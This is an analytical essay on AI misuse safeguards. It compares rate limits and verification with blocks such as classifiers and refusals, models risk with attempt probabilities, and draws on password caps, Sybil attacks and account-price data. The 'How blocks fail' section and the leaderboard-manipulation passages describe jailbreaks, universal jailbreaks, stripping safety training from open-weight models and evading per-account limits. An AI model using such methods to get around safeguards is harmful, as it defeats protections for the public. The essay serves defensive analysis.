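# When slowing attackers is enough and when AI safeguards must block outright

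## Safeguards that slow misuse and safeguards that stop it

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards against misuse. Misuse here means people using an AI system to cause harm, and does not include harm from the system's own errors or aims. Some safeguards only make misuse slower, more expensive or more laborious, while others are meant to stop it outright.

A spammer who wants a chatbot to write 50,000 different scam messages would need 250 days on a service that limits each account to 200 messages a day. The spammer would have to wait, pay for more accounts or find another tool, and the operator hopes that the campaign stops being worth the trouble. The same limit gives little protection against a person who asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, because a handful of good answers may be all that person needs. In that case, the operator wants the service to give no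 such answers.

The cap is a friction control, a safeguard that makes misuse slower, more expensive or more laborious without forbidding it. A cap on how many requests an account can make in a given time is called a rate limit. Other friction controls are verification steps (checks on who users are or what they are entitled to do before they get access), staged access (releasing a capability to a few chosen users first and to others later) and cooldowns (required waits before an action takes effect or can be repeated). The pathogen request calls for a block, a safeguard meant to stop every instance of a given harmful use. Refusals and filters that halt the answer are both blocks.

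The harms also differ in how they depend on the number of successful attempts. Spam is a volume harm, so its total grows roughly in proportion to that number. In a single-success harm, the first successful attempt causes most of the damage. An accumulating harm occurs only after the same actor has made many successful requests. A weapons project that takes months of advice may be an accumulating harm, and if it is, a cap would help more against it than the pathogen example suggests.

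### One request, from sign-up to ban

Most of these controls work only on a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's computers and the user sees only the answers. The order varies by company, but a typical request goes through roughly the following steps.

Sign-up is the first step, and it requires an email address and perhaps a phone number or a payment card. This only slows misuse, by making someone who runs three hundred accounts repeat three hundred times what an honest user does once. A verification step may follow. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes one for cybersecurity, in which the company ties its more capable or permissive help to a user's identity and record of trust. Verification stops people who cannot pass it and slows those who can borrow or forge the right credentials. A rate limit then counts each request regardless of its content,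 so a first question about pathogens passes as easily as any other first question.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or stops harmful ones. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. An input classifier is a block, but it also wrongly stops some legitimate requests, which are called false positives. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, a classifier tuned to miss fewer harmful requests will also stop more harmless ones. Some developers accept this on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of content that the classifier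 stops even though it is very likely harmless.

A request that gets through reaches the main model, which may itself refuse. Developers train this behaviour with examples of good refusals and human ratings of answers. Refusal is a shallow block because the training changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying ability in place. OpenAI can also make its model GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

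If the model does answer, an output classifier can check the text as the model produces it and stop the response partway. This second filter is useful because a harmless-looking question can have a dangerous answer.

The remaining safeguards act after the request. Logging doesn't block anything at that moment, but it lets the company find patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and its other models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Human reviewers then read some of what the classifiers flag. The Frontier Model Forum considers people harder to fool than automated filters in ambiguous cases, but slow and difficult to scale. For penalties, *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's overview from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, lists a warning, a temporary reduction of access and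 a ban. A ban stops the account, but the person can sign up again, so it only slows them. The value of these last steps therefore depends on the response time, which is how long a defender needs to stop misuse after detecting it. If the harm happens sooner than that, the log is useful only as evidence.

Developers also hand some risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, which sends suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began telling users developing frontier language models about each fallback only after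 researchers objected.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model withholds only the help that the stronger model could add. Developers worry about uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give. An attacker whose request falls back still gets whatever the weaker model can offer, so rerouting protects only where that model's uplift is small. A false positive harms an honest user less than a refusal would, so a developer can reroute a wider range of requests than it could refuse. That range can be very wide. Anthropic advises professional biologists against using Fable 5 for research because so many of their questions would fall back.

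### How blocks fail

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Clifford notes that users jailbroke GPT-4 within 24 hours of its release, after OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. Defences have improved a good deal since then. Even so, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point to a crowd-sourced collection of over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and they judge that the success rate of attacks is falling but still relatively high. Developers have begun to build the attacker's persistence into their tests. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker gets a budget of *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate can only stay level or fall as *n* grows. (The test leaves out the classifiers that surround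 the model in real use, so it understates the protection of the whole service.)

A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker can find it once and reuse it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. The effort needed to find one is rising, at least for some models and some kinds of request. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed between two models released six months apart, which the UK government describes as a rise from minutes to several hours. That is progress, but an expert could still do several hours' work in a day. Fable 5 appears to have held up longer. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to look for flaws through a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards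 one in a brief first round of testing.

Open-weight models remove most of the obstacles an attacker faces, because anyone can download and run them out of reach of the developer's limits and bans. The only safeguard that comes with the download is the model's own refusal, and determined users can remove that too. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several models in Meta's Llama family for under $200. A developer also can't recall a model once people have copies. The most promising defence that Bengio and colleagues report is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may weaken useful abilities. They also estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, a block on a hosted model may be useful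 for less than a year before a comparable model is available with no effective block, unless its makers have removed the dangerous knowledge.

### A block also works by delay

In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" for the company to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic is therefore applying the reasoning behind friction controls to some of its strictest blocks.

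Any block that an attacker can bypass with effort works partly by delay, so friction controls and blocks differ in aim and in degree. Operators count a rate limit as a success if a spammer gives up after 200 messages, but they count a block on the pathogen question as a failure if even one complete answer gets through. The effort an attacker needs for each success ranges from a few cents and a day's wait to weeks of expert work, with no obvious point where slowing becomes stopping.

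Rate limits and blocks still differ in practice in how they spread an attacker's effort. A rate limit imposes the same wait however many messages the attacker has already sent. With a block, nearly all the effort goes into finding a way around it. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, each further request takes almost no effort until the developer notices and closes the gap. A block may therefore hold for months and then fail suddenly for everyone who has the method. This makes the controls that slow attackers more important than they look. Failed attempts leave a record, and an attacker who needs several hundred of them may lose the account before finding one that works. If the attacker does succeed, the rate limit determines how much the account can extract before it is banned.

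### From GPT-2 to the current lists

AI developers tried delaying misuse before they had effective ways to block it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published progressively larger versions over the following months and the complete model that November. Because these were downloadable files, the staged release only delayed access to the full model by about nine months. OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently in 2020. It kept the model on its own servers, admitted developers from a waiting list until November 2021, set usage quotas and reviewed apps before they went live. It could also cut off a customer's access, which was impossible once someone had downloaded GPT-2.

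As models grew more capable, the debate shifted from timing their release to restricting particular abilities. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide countermeasures into those that act before an attacker has the capability, those that act while the harm is spreading, and those that act afterwards through penalties and remedies. Earlier measures tend to restrict more legitimate use, so they prefer later ones where those are enough. They think restricting capabilities is most justified when the harm is severe, the alternatives are weak, or the restriction can be well targeted.

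The Frontier Model Forum now groups its members' safeguards into five classes. It does not sort them by whether they slow or stop misuse, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the Forum's descriptions.

| Class | Examples | Effect on a would-be attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filtering training data; removing specific knowledge after training | Stops, unless the attacker can put the knowledge back |
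| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Stops, until a jailbreak works |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers, human review, ending a session | Stops if it halts the answer; slows if it leads to a later penalty |
| Access control | User verification, access tiers, staged deployment | Stops those who cannot qualify; slows the rest |
| Supporting ecosystem | Sharing threat information, better screening of DNA orders | Strengthens other defenders |

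Bengio and colleagues give two longer lists that include many of the same safeguards. Their management practices include user vetting, continuous monitoring, acceptable use policies and staged release. Their technical safeguards include data curation, training against known attacks, content filters and monitoring of user interactions. They rate content filters as very effective at reducing misuse but note that some attacks still get past them, so they favour using several independent layers rather than relying on any one.

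Neither list has a separate entry for rate limits. The Frontier Model Forum mentions them in a passage on sandboxing, as a way to contain a misbehaving model, but doesn't discuss spammers there. Its document is about weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own, and the Forum probably saw a daily message cap as a minor tool against any of those.

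## How harm grows with the number of successful attempts

A rate limit reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make. The protection it provides depends on how harm grows with the number of successful attempts, and fairly simple probability is enough to calculate it.

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*. On average, *np* attempts succeed. All *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

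The total damage from a volume harm such as spam depends on *np*, the expected number of successful attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of cybercrime by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In an invented example, 10 attackers who each made 200 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $100 million of damage a year. Halving the number of attempts would halve the expected damage.

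If one success is enough to cause the harm, a second copy of the same dangerous answer adds little, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success. For a harm that accumulates and needs *k* successes, we need the chance of at least *k*, which is 1 minus the sum of the chances of getting exactly 0 through *k* − 1 successes.

### A worked example

Suppose a service lets through one harmful request in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), and an attacker sends 1,000 requests a day for 30 days. The table shows the effect of tightening the operator's daily limit. The last column is for an accumulating harm that needs ten successes, a number chosen only for illustration.

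| Requests the attacker can make | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day for 30 days | 30 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100 a day for 30 days | 3 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10 a day for 30 days | 0.3 | 26% | Practically zero |
| 1 a day for 30 days | 0.03 | 3% | Practically zero |
| 10 a day for 300 days | 3 | 95% | 0.1% |

Cutting the attempts by 90% prevents 27 of the 30 expected successes, which is an excellent result against spam. It barely hinders an attacker who needs only one answer, because the chance of getting it drops only from near certainty to 95%. But an attacker who needs ten answers becomes very unlikely to get them.

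A rate limit therefore protects against a single-success harm only where *np* stays well below one. In that range, the chance of a success is nearly equal to *np*, so halving the attempts nearly halves the risk. When *np* is well above one, tightening the limit can inconvenience many honest users while barely reducing the risk. Reducing the risk to 1% in this example would mean allowing about ten attempts in total.

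In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by *np*, which equals 1. They are right that harmful outputs average one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without any.

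The last row of the table shows the effect of time. An attacker limited to ten requests a day can make 3,000 in 300 days, and the chance of success is then back at 95%. A daily limit only controls how fast *np* grows, so *np* will eventually pass one unless something else ends the attack, such as a ban, a repaired filter, or the attacker losing interest. A permanent limit of ten attempts in total would hold the chance at 1%, however patient the attacker was.

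When any attacker's success would harm the same public, the relevant *n* is the total number of attempts across all attackers. Suppose an operator permanently limits each attacker to ten attempts, leaving each with a 1% chance of success. If a thousand people try, they make 10,000 attempts in total and succeed ten times on average. Someone guarding one bank account can ignore thieves who are busy with other accounts, but with a dangerous pathogen, the public is harmed whichever attacker succeeds.

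### When attempts are unequal

Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five fairly small open-weight models, 10,000 times each and without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 random samples was harmful for 74% of them. The other 26% never produced a harmful answer, and for Olmo-3-7B that share was 82%. So *p* is sizeable for some questions and close to zero for others. These models are much weaker than the leading ones and had no classifiers around them, so their failure rates probably don't carry over to a commercial service, though there is no obvious reason why the unevenness between questions wouldn't.

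Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of success. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If a request has 1,000 wordings, of which 999 never work and one works half the time, an attacker who tries each wording once has a 50% chance of success, whereas putting the average *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ gives 39%. An attacker who notices which wording came close and retries it will do better still.

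The simple model's biggest weakness is that attackers learn from refusals and adjust. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, in which *p* jumps from nearly zero to nearly one. An attacker limited to ten requests a day can then succeed almost ten times a day.

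An operator who wants to keep *np* below one has to know *p*, and small probabilities are hard to measure. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. Jones and colleagues use a better method, which extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, a tenfold difference in *p* is enough to raise the attacker's chance of success from 26% to 95% in the table.

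### PINs and passwords

Guessing a PIN is a single-success harm, since one right guess opens the account, but a cap on tries works very well against it. A thief with three tries at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The cap works because it is permanent, so the thief can't come back the next day for three more tries.

The US government once wrote its password rule in terms of this probability. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) describes a federal requirement that the chance of anyone guessing a password over its lifetime be at most 1 in 1,024 for the lowest level of assurance, and 1 in 16,384 for the next. A random four-digit PIN meets the first limit only if attackers get no more than nine guesses over its lifetime. Even one guess would exceed the second limit, so a system at that level would need a longer PIN.

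The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's technical standards, sets the current limit on failed logins in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), with details in its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. After at most 100 consecutive failures, a service must disable the password or other login method, and the owner has to register it again. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering a locked account. NIST gives the example of a six-digit one-time code, which 100 guesses have about a 0.01% chance of matching. For a PIN that unlocks a security device, the maximum is ten tries.

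NIST's cap doesn't limit the total number of guesses over time, because a service should reset the count when the owner logs in successfully. An attacker who made 99 guesses at one-time codes between the owner's daily logins could make about 36,000 in a year. That would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.01% to about 3.5%, which is about 350 times as high but still well below one half.

An hourly limit is far weaker. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, required in version 4 of its standard that no account allow more than 100 failed attempts an hour, according to OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*. The number is the same as NIST's. But 100 an hour is 876,000 a year, and an attacker working at that pace would run through every four-digit PIN in 100 hours. (OWASP lists other defences alongside the cap, including longer and longer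 delays and a ban on the most common passwords, so the cap doesn't have to do the job alone.)

NIST's rule for fingerprint and face checks combines a delay with a final limit. After five failures, or ten if the system can detect fakes, the device must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with fake detection, it must switch the check off. NIST accepts systems that wrongly match a stranger up to once in 10,000 tries. With only the 30-second wait, an attacker could make 2,880 tries a day and, if the tries were independent, would have a 25% chance of getting in within a day. The limit of 50 holds that chance to 0.5%, however long the attacker keeps trying.

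AI companies can't copy this directly. A login system knows which guesses were wrong, and honest people rarely get their password wrong 100 times in a row, so the operator can set *n* very low without bothering many of them. An AI service that allows 200 messages a day counts every message, and most are harmless. The nearest equivalent would be a lifetime cap on requests that a classifier has flagged. It would miss whatever the classifier misses, and it would eventually lock out honest users whose work keeps triggering the classifier. Login caps have a milder form of the same problem, since anyone can lock the owner out by deliberately guessing wrong enough times.

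This protection works only if the attacker has to submit each guess to the service. Services normally store passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file of hashes can hash guesses on a private computer and compare the results with the file, where the website's cap of 100 attempts doesn't apply. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts the speed of such offline attacks at many billions of guesses a second. At ten billion a second, a thief could try every password of eight lowercase letters in about 21 seconds, and every possible value of a fixed six-digit PIN in a ten-thousandth of a second.

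After the theft, protection depends on how many passwords are possible and how much computation each guess takes. Fifteen random lowercase letters would take over 5,000 years at the same speed, and 15 characters is NIST's minimum for a password used on its own. NIST also requires services to use deliberately slow hashing methods and to mix a different random value into each hash, so that the thief has to attack each account separately. Downloading an open-weight model gets around a limit on attempts just as stealing a password file does, because the attempts then run on a computer where nobody enforces the limit.

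A cap on each account can also fail without any theft, if the attacker doesn't care which account opens. Someone who makes three guesses at each of 10,000 accounts with four-digit PINs can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one. Each owner still faces a risk of only 0.03%, so the cap protects each customer better than it protects the bank.

### Sorting the hard cases

Bulk phishing, in which criminals send similar fraudulent messages to very large numbers of people, is a volume harm. Most recipients ignore the message, and each success brings in about the same modest amount. A limit on AI requests reduces this harm only if the criminal needs new text for each victim. If one well-written message works for everybody, the criminal can get it from the AI once and send it 50,000 times. The limit has to apply to whatever the attacker needs in quantity, which may be the emails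 rather than the AI's answers.

Phishing aimed at one person, by contrast, is a single-success harm. An attacker who wants to trick a particular finance director into making a payment needs one convincing message and perhaps a few follow-ups, which no reasonable daily cap would prevent. US complaint figures give a rough idea of the difference in scale. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), recorded 191,561 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2025 and 24,768 of business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. IC3 puts losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, or roughly $120,000 per complaint. It doesn't list phishing among the ten costliest types of crime, so phishing losses were below the tenth's $282 million, or less than $1,500 per complaint. The comparison is crude because a phishing email may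 lead to a loss that IC3 files under another heading.

Whether an attack counts as volume harm depends on the attacker's aim. A criminal who would be happy with any of 50,000 victims is doing volume harm, but one who sends the same message with a single victim in mind is not. Both might ask an AI service to write a polite payment reminder from a supplier, and the two requests would look much the same to the service.

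Self-spreading malware, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, belongs with the single-success harms. Its damage rises with the number of infected machines, but the attacker has to release it successfully only once. After that the program makes its own attempts, which don't pass through the AI service or count towards any account's limit. The argument for classing it as a volume harm is that a person without much skill may need a lot of help to write a working program, in which case a cap could slow the writing. That argument doesn't apply to anyone who already has a working program, and it gets weaker as models become able to do the whole job from one instruction.

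A real case of a false video before a vote occurred in Ireland in October 2025. A fake news bulletin from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ appeared on Facebook, showing the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* reported on it two days before the vote. The video was online for almost 12 hours and people shared it nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). The Journal counted more than 160,000 views on Facebook, while RTÉ reported only thousands. The head of Ireland's Electoral Commission later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video within minutes, as RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* reports. If so, it stayed online for hours after it was detected.

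One convincing video can be enough to do the harm, so a cap on how many videos an account may generate would not have stopped this one. It counts as a single-success harm, but only in the last few days before the vote. Six months before an election, the candidate could deny the story and nearly everyone would hear the denial before voting. Connolly had two days to respond, and she won. Had the video appeared on the morning of the vote, some people might have stayed at home before any correction reached them. According to a researcher RTÉ interviewed, the people behind it had also been publishing false videos for weeks. If they wanted to wear down trust in the news rather than change one result, the videos were a volume harm to which each one added a little, and a cap would have helped somewhat.

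The standard example of an accumulating harm is a weapon that takes months of questions to develop. Murray and colleagues model cyberattacks similarly, with an attacker who must succeed at every step and gains nothing from partial success. An attacker with an 80% chance of success at each of ten steps has only an 11% chance of finishing. A developer could therefore prevent a lot of harm by blocking one necessary step, if the attacker can't get around it.

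A cap is less reliable here than the table suggests, because the attacker keeps every useful answer. Someone who needs 500 good answers and gets ten a day will have them in 50 days, or in five days with ten accounts. The number needed also depends on what the attacker already knows. A beginner may need hundreds of answers to build a weapon, but a trained scientist who is stuck on one step may need only one, which makes the same weapon a single-success harm for that person. This is a large part of why developers prefer to block help with biological weapons instead of rationing it. If a developer can't tell how much a user already knows, it would be rash to assume the user is a beginner.

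### Severity and reversibility

These classes don't describe how bad a harm is or whether anyone can remedy it. A single-success harm can be small, like the theft of one game account, and a volume harm can add up to billions of dollars. The table roughly rates some of the cases above on all three properties.

| Harm | Class | Severity of one success | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phishing for card numbers | Volume | Small | Mostly, if the bank refunds the money and replaces the card |
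| Break-in to one person's private messages | Single-success | Serious for the victim | No, a new password doesn't make the thief forget them |
| Self-spreading malware that destroys files | Single-success | Possibly very large | Partly, where victims have backups |
| False video of a candidate withdrawing | Single-success close to the vote | Depends on how close the race is | Only until people have voted |
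| Weapon built with months of advice | Accumulating for a beginner | Possibly enormous | No |

The harm a mistake does to the operator's users and everyone else depends on how reversible it is. A bank can let a few fraudulent payments through if it can refund them later. But taking down private messages or a sexual image made of a real person doesn't undo what people have already seen. Likewise, a company can close an account that obtained dangerous knowledge, but it can't take the knowledge back.

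OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates some of these properties in its criteria for which model abilities to track most closely. The severity criterion requires that the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Another criterion requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it. A slow harm can therefore meet this criterion if nobody could stop it once it had begun. The framework also distinguishes between kinds of cyberattack. At its "High" level of ability, the main concern is that AI will increase the volume of ordinary attacks. At the "Critical" level, a single actor could cause a catastrophe by breaking into military or industrial systems.

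In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach and added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. The risks it covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses "arising from a single incident". This wording suits harms that take only one successful attempt, but it leaves out much of the harm that builds up over many. Business email compromise cost its reported victims three times the $1 billion threshold in 2025, but each case is a separate incident with an average loss of about $120,000, so it would take more than 8,000 typical cases to reach the threshold.

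## Rate limits and the price of an account

A rate limit applies to each account, but one person can have many accounts. A spammer who would need 250 days to get 50,000 scam messages through one account could get them in a day through 250 accounts. How well the limit slows the spammer therefore depends on how much the other 249 accounts cost.

That price doesn't have to be high to deter some attackers, because a volume harm often earns very little per attempt. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured the earnings from spam in *Spamalytics* (2008). They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its pharmacy adverts to point to a copy of the shop that recorded attempted purchases without taking money. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails. The going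 rate for sending spam was reportedly about $80 per million. The researchers concluded that such a campaign made sense only for someone who could send email far more cheaply, perhaps the operators of Storm.

An extra cost of a thousandth of a cent per email would have wiped out the spam campaign's revenue, and no honest user would have noticed it. AI may weaken this protection by making messages more persuasive. If ten times as many recipients had bought something, the spammer could have paid ten times as much per email.

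### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Some limits work without putting a price on anything. In 2018 and 2019 the messaging service WhatsApp reduced the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once, eventually to five worldwide, and reported that forwarding fell by 25%. In April 2020 it allowed users to forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Within weeks it reported a 70% drop in forwards of these messages. Both figures come from the company, and they measure forwards, not how many people were misled. Users could also get around the limit by copying and pasting.

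Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), using an epidemic model and data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In their simulations, the limit considerably delayed the spread of false content but didn't stop the most viral items. One likely reason is that a chat could be a group of up to 256 people, so a single user could still reach more than a thousand people at once.

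Most people who forward a rumour aren't attackers. They have one phone number and won't buy another just to send the rumour to a sixth group, so a limit on each account is close to a limit on each person. An organised campaign has much more reason to buy extra numbers.

### Forged identities

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked whether a computer network could stop one participant from posing as many. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share work without a central operator. These systems often give the same task to several computers in case one is faulty or hostile, but this doesn't help if one attacker controls them all.

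Without a trusted authority, the network can only test newcomers by asking them to do something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving many hard puzzles at once. But the test can't be harder than the weakest honest computer can manage, so an attacker with 50 times that computer's resources can always pass as 50 participants. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same machine for the next puzzle, with no limit on the number of identities.

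Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who already controls *q* identities can admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with very modest resources can gain some extra identities this way, unless all honest members run their tests at the same time. Douceur argues that no large network could meet all these conditions, and that some authority therefore has to certify identities.

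An AI company can be the central authority for its own service, so Douceur's proof doesn't show that limits on accounts must fail. But companies often rely on phone numbers, email addresses and bank cards, which other organizations issue for their own purposes. Douceur warned that a system relying on identities issued by others can lose its protection when the issuer changes something apparently unrelated. His point about timing also applies, because people sign up to a website one after another. A puzzle at sign-up therefore takes an attacker a little effort for each account but doesn't limit the total number of accounts.

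### The attacker's costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the attacker's costs into a formula. For an attack that needs *N* actions,

total cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × price of an account + *N* × cost of an action + set-up cost

Here *m* is the number of actions the attacker can get out of each account, and ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ is the number of accounts needed, rounded up. A large attack spreads the set-up cost over many actions, so each action costs roughly the price of an account divided by *m*, plus the cost of the action itself. An attacker who wants money will stop if that total exceeds what the average action earns.

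The paper applies the formula to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Someone who wants to push a particular model up the ranking must first recognise its answers. The researchers found that a simple detector based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most of the models tested. Building it for 200 questions cost at most $440.

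They then simulated the attack on records of 1.7 million real votes. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first place took 3,127 votes. It also took about 206,000 interactions with the site, because the attacker had to keep asking questions until the right model turned up. With no defences, one account would be enough for all of this, and the $440 would be nearly the whole cost. (Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots, and it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.)

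Each defence changes one part of the formula. Requiring visitors to log in raises the price of an account, and limiting each account lowers *m*. The researchers suggest basing the limit on how honest visitors behave, such as the median number of questions they ask. Bans also lower *m*, since an attacker gets only 100 actions from an account that the operator bans after 100. A daily limit without bans does not cap *m* for an attacker who is willing to wait.

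The operator has to identify attackers before it can ban them. The researchers compared each account's votes with the preferences of ordinary voters. This exposed attackers who voted at random whenever their favoured model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking instead. The operator could catch this second group by publishing a slightly altered ranking and looking for accounts whose votes followed the alterations, though honest readers would then see a less accurate ranking. The researchers concede that no defence would stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people to vote.

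### What an account costs

Many websites check new users by texting a code to a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards rent out numbers just long enough to receive the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in Science, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

Account prices vary widely between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025 of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. At the US price, the spammer's 250 accounts would cost $65. The next table applies three of these prices to the 206,000 interactions in the leaderboard attack, assuming the site requires only a phone number.

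| Price of one verification | 100 interactions per account (2,060 accounts) | 10 interactions per account (20,600 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK) | $206 | $2,060 |
| $0.26 (US) | $536 | $5,356 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $10,156 | $101,558 |

Making a rate limit ten times as strict multiplies an attacker's total spending on accounts by ten, and so does a tenfold rise in the price of each account. The stricter limit would also stop many honest visitors, but these visitors would hardly notice the higher price because they already have a phone number to sign up with.

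The leaderboard researchers also proposed that the site ignore votes on questions that someone had already used, which would cost the attacker far more. The attacker would need a new detector for every question, at about $2.20 each, or more than $450,000 for 206,000 interactions. This wouldn't work against a company promoting its own model, however, because the company could hide a recognisable signal in the model's answers.

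Attackers can buy phone numbers from whichever country is cheapest, so a site that accepts numbers from any country is protected only by the lowest price. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are relatively expensive, at $1.02 and $0.89 on average, which the Cambridge team attributes to other users being able to see the phone number. A campaign aimed at one country therefore needs numbers from that country. Before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The team found no such link between elections and prices for Facebook, where most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about one country's election was registered in another.

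List prices understate the cost of an account because some verifications fail. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time, while another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but rejected by many platforms. At the 21% success rate, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the list price for each account that worked.

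The index also gives some evidence that regulation can raise prices. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, though they still sold numbers from other countries. Even in Japan an account costs less than $5, which is enough to make most bulk spam unprofitable but trivial for an attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from each account.

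### CAPTCHAs now that AI solves them

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computer programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights. In the cost formula, it raises the cost of each action, or the price of an account if the site uses it only at sign-up.

Attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs long before AI was good at solving them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) studied the services that offered this and found a price of around $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. At that price, requiring one for each interaction would have added about $206 to the cost of the leaderboard attack. Requiring one for each email would have made the Storm campaign unprofitable, because it would have added $1,000 to the cost of sending a million emails, which earned less than $8.

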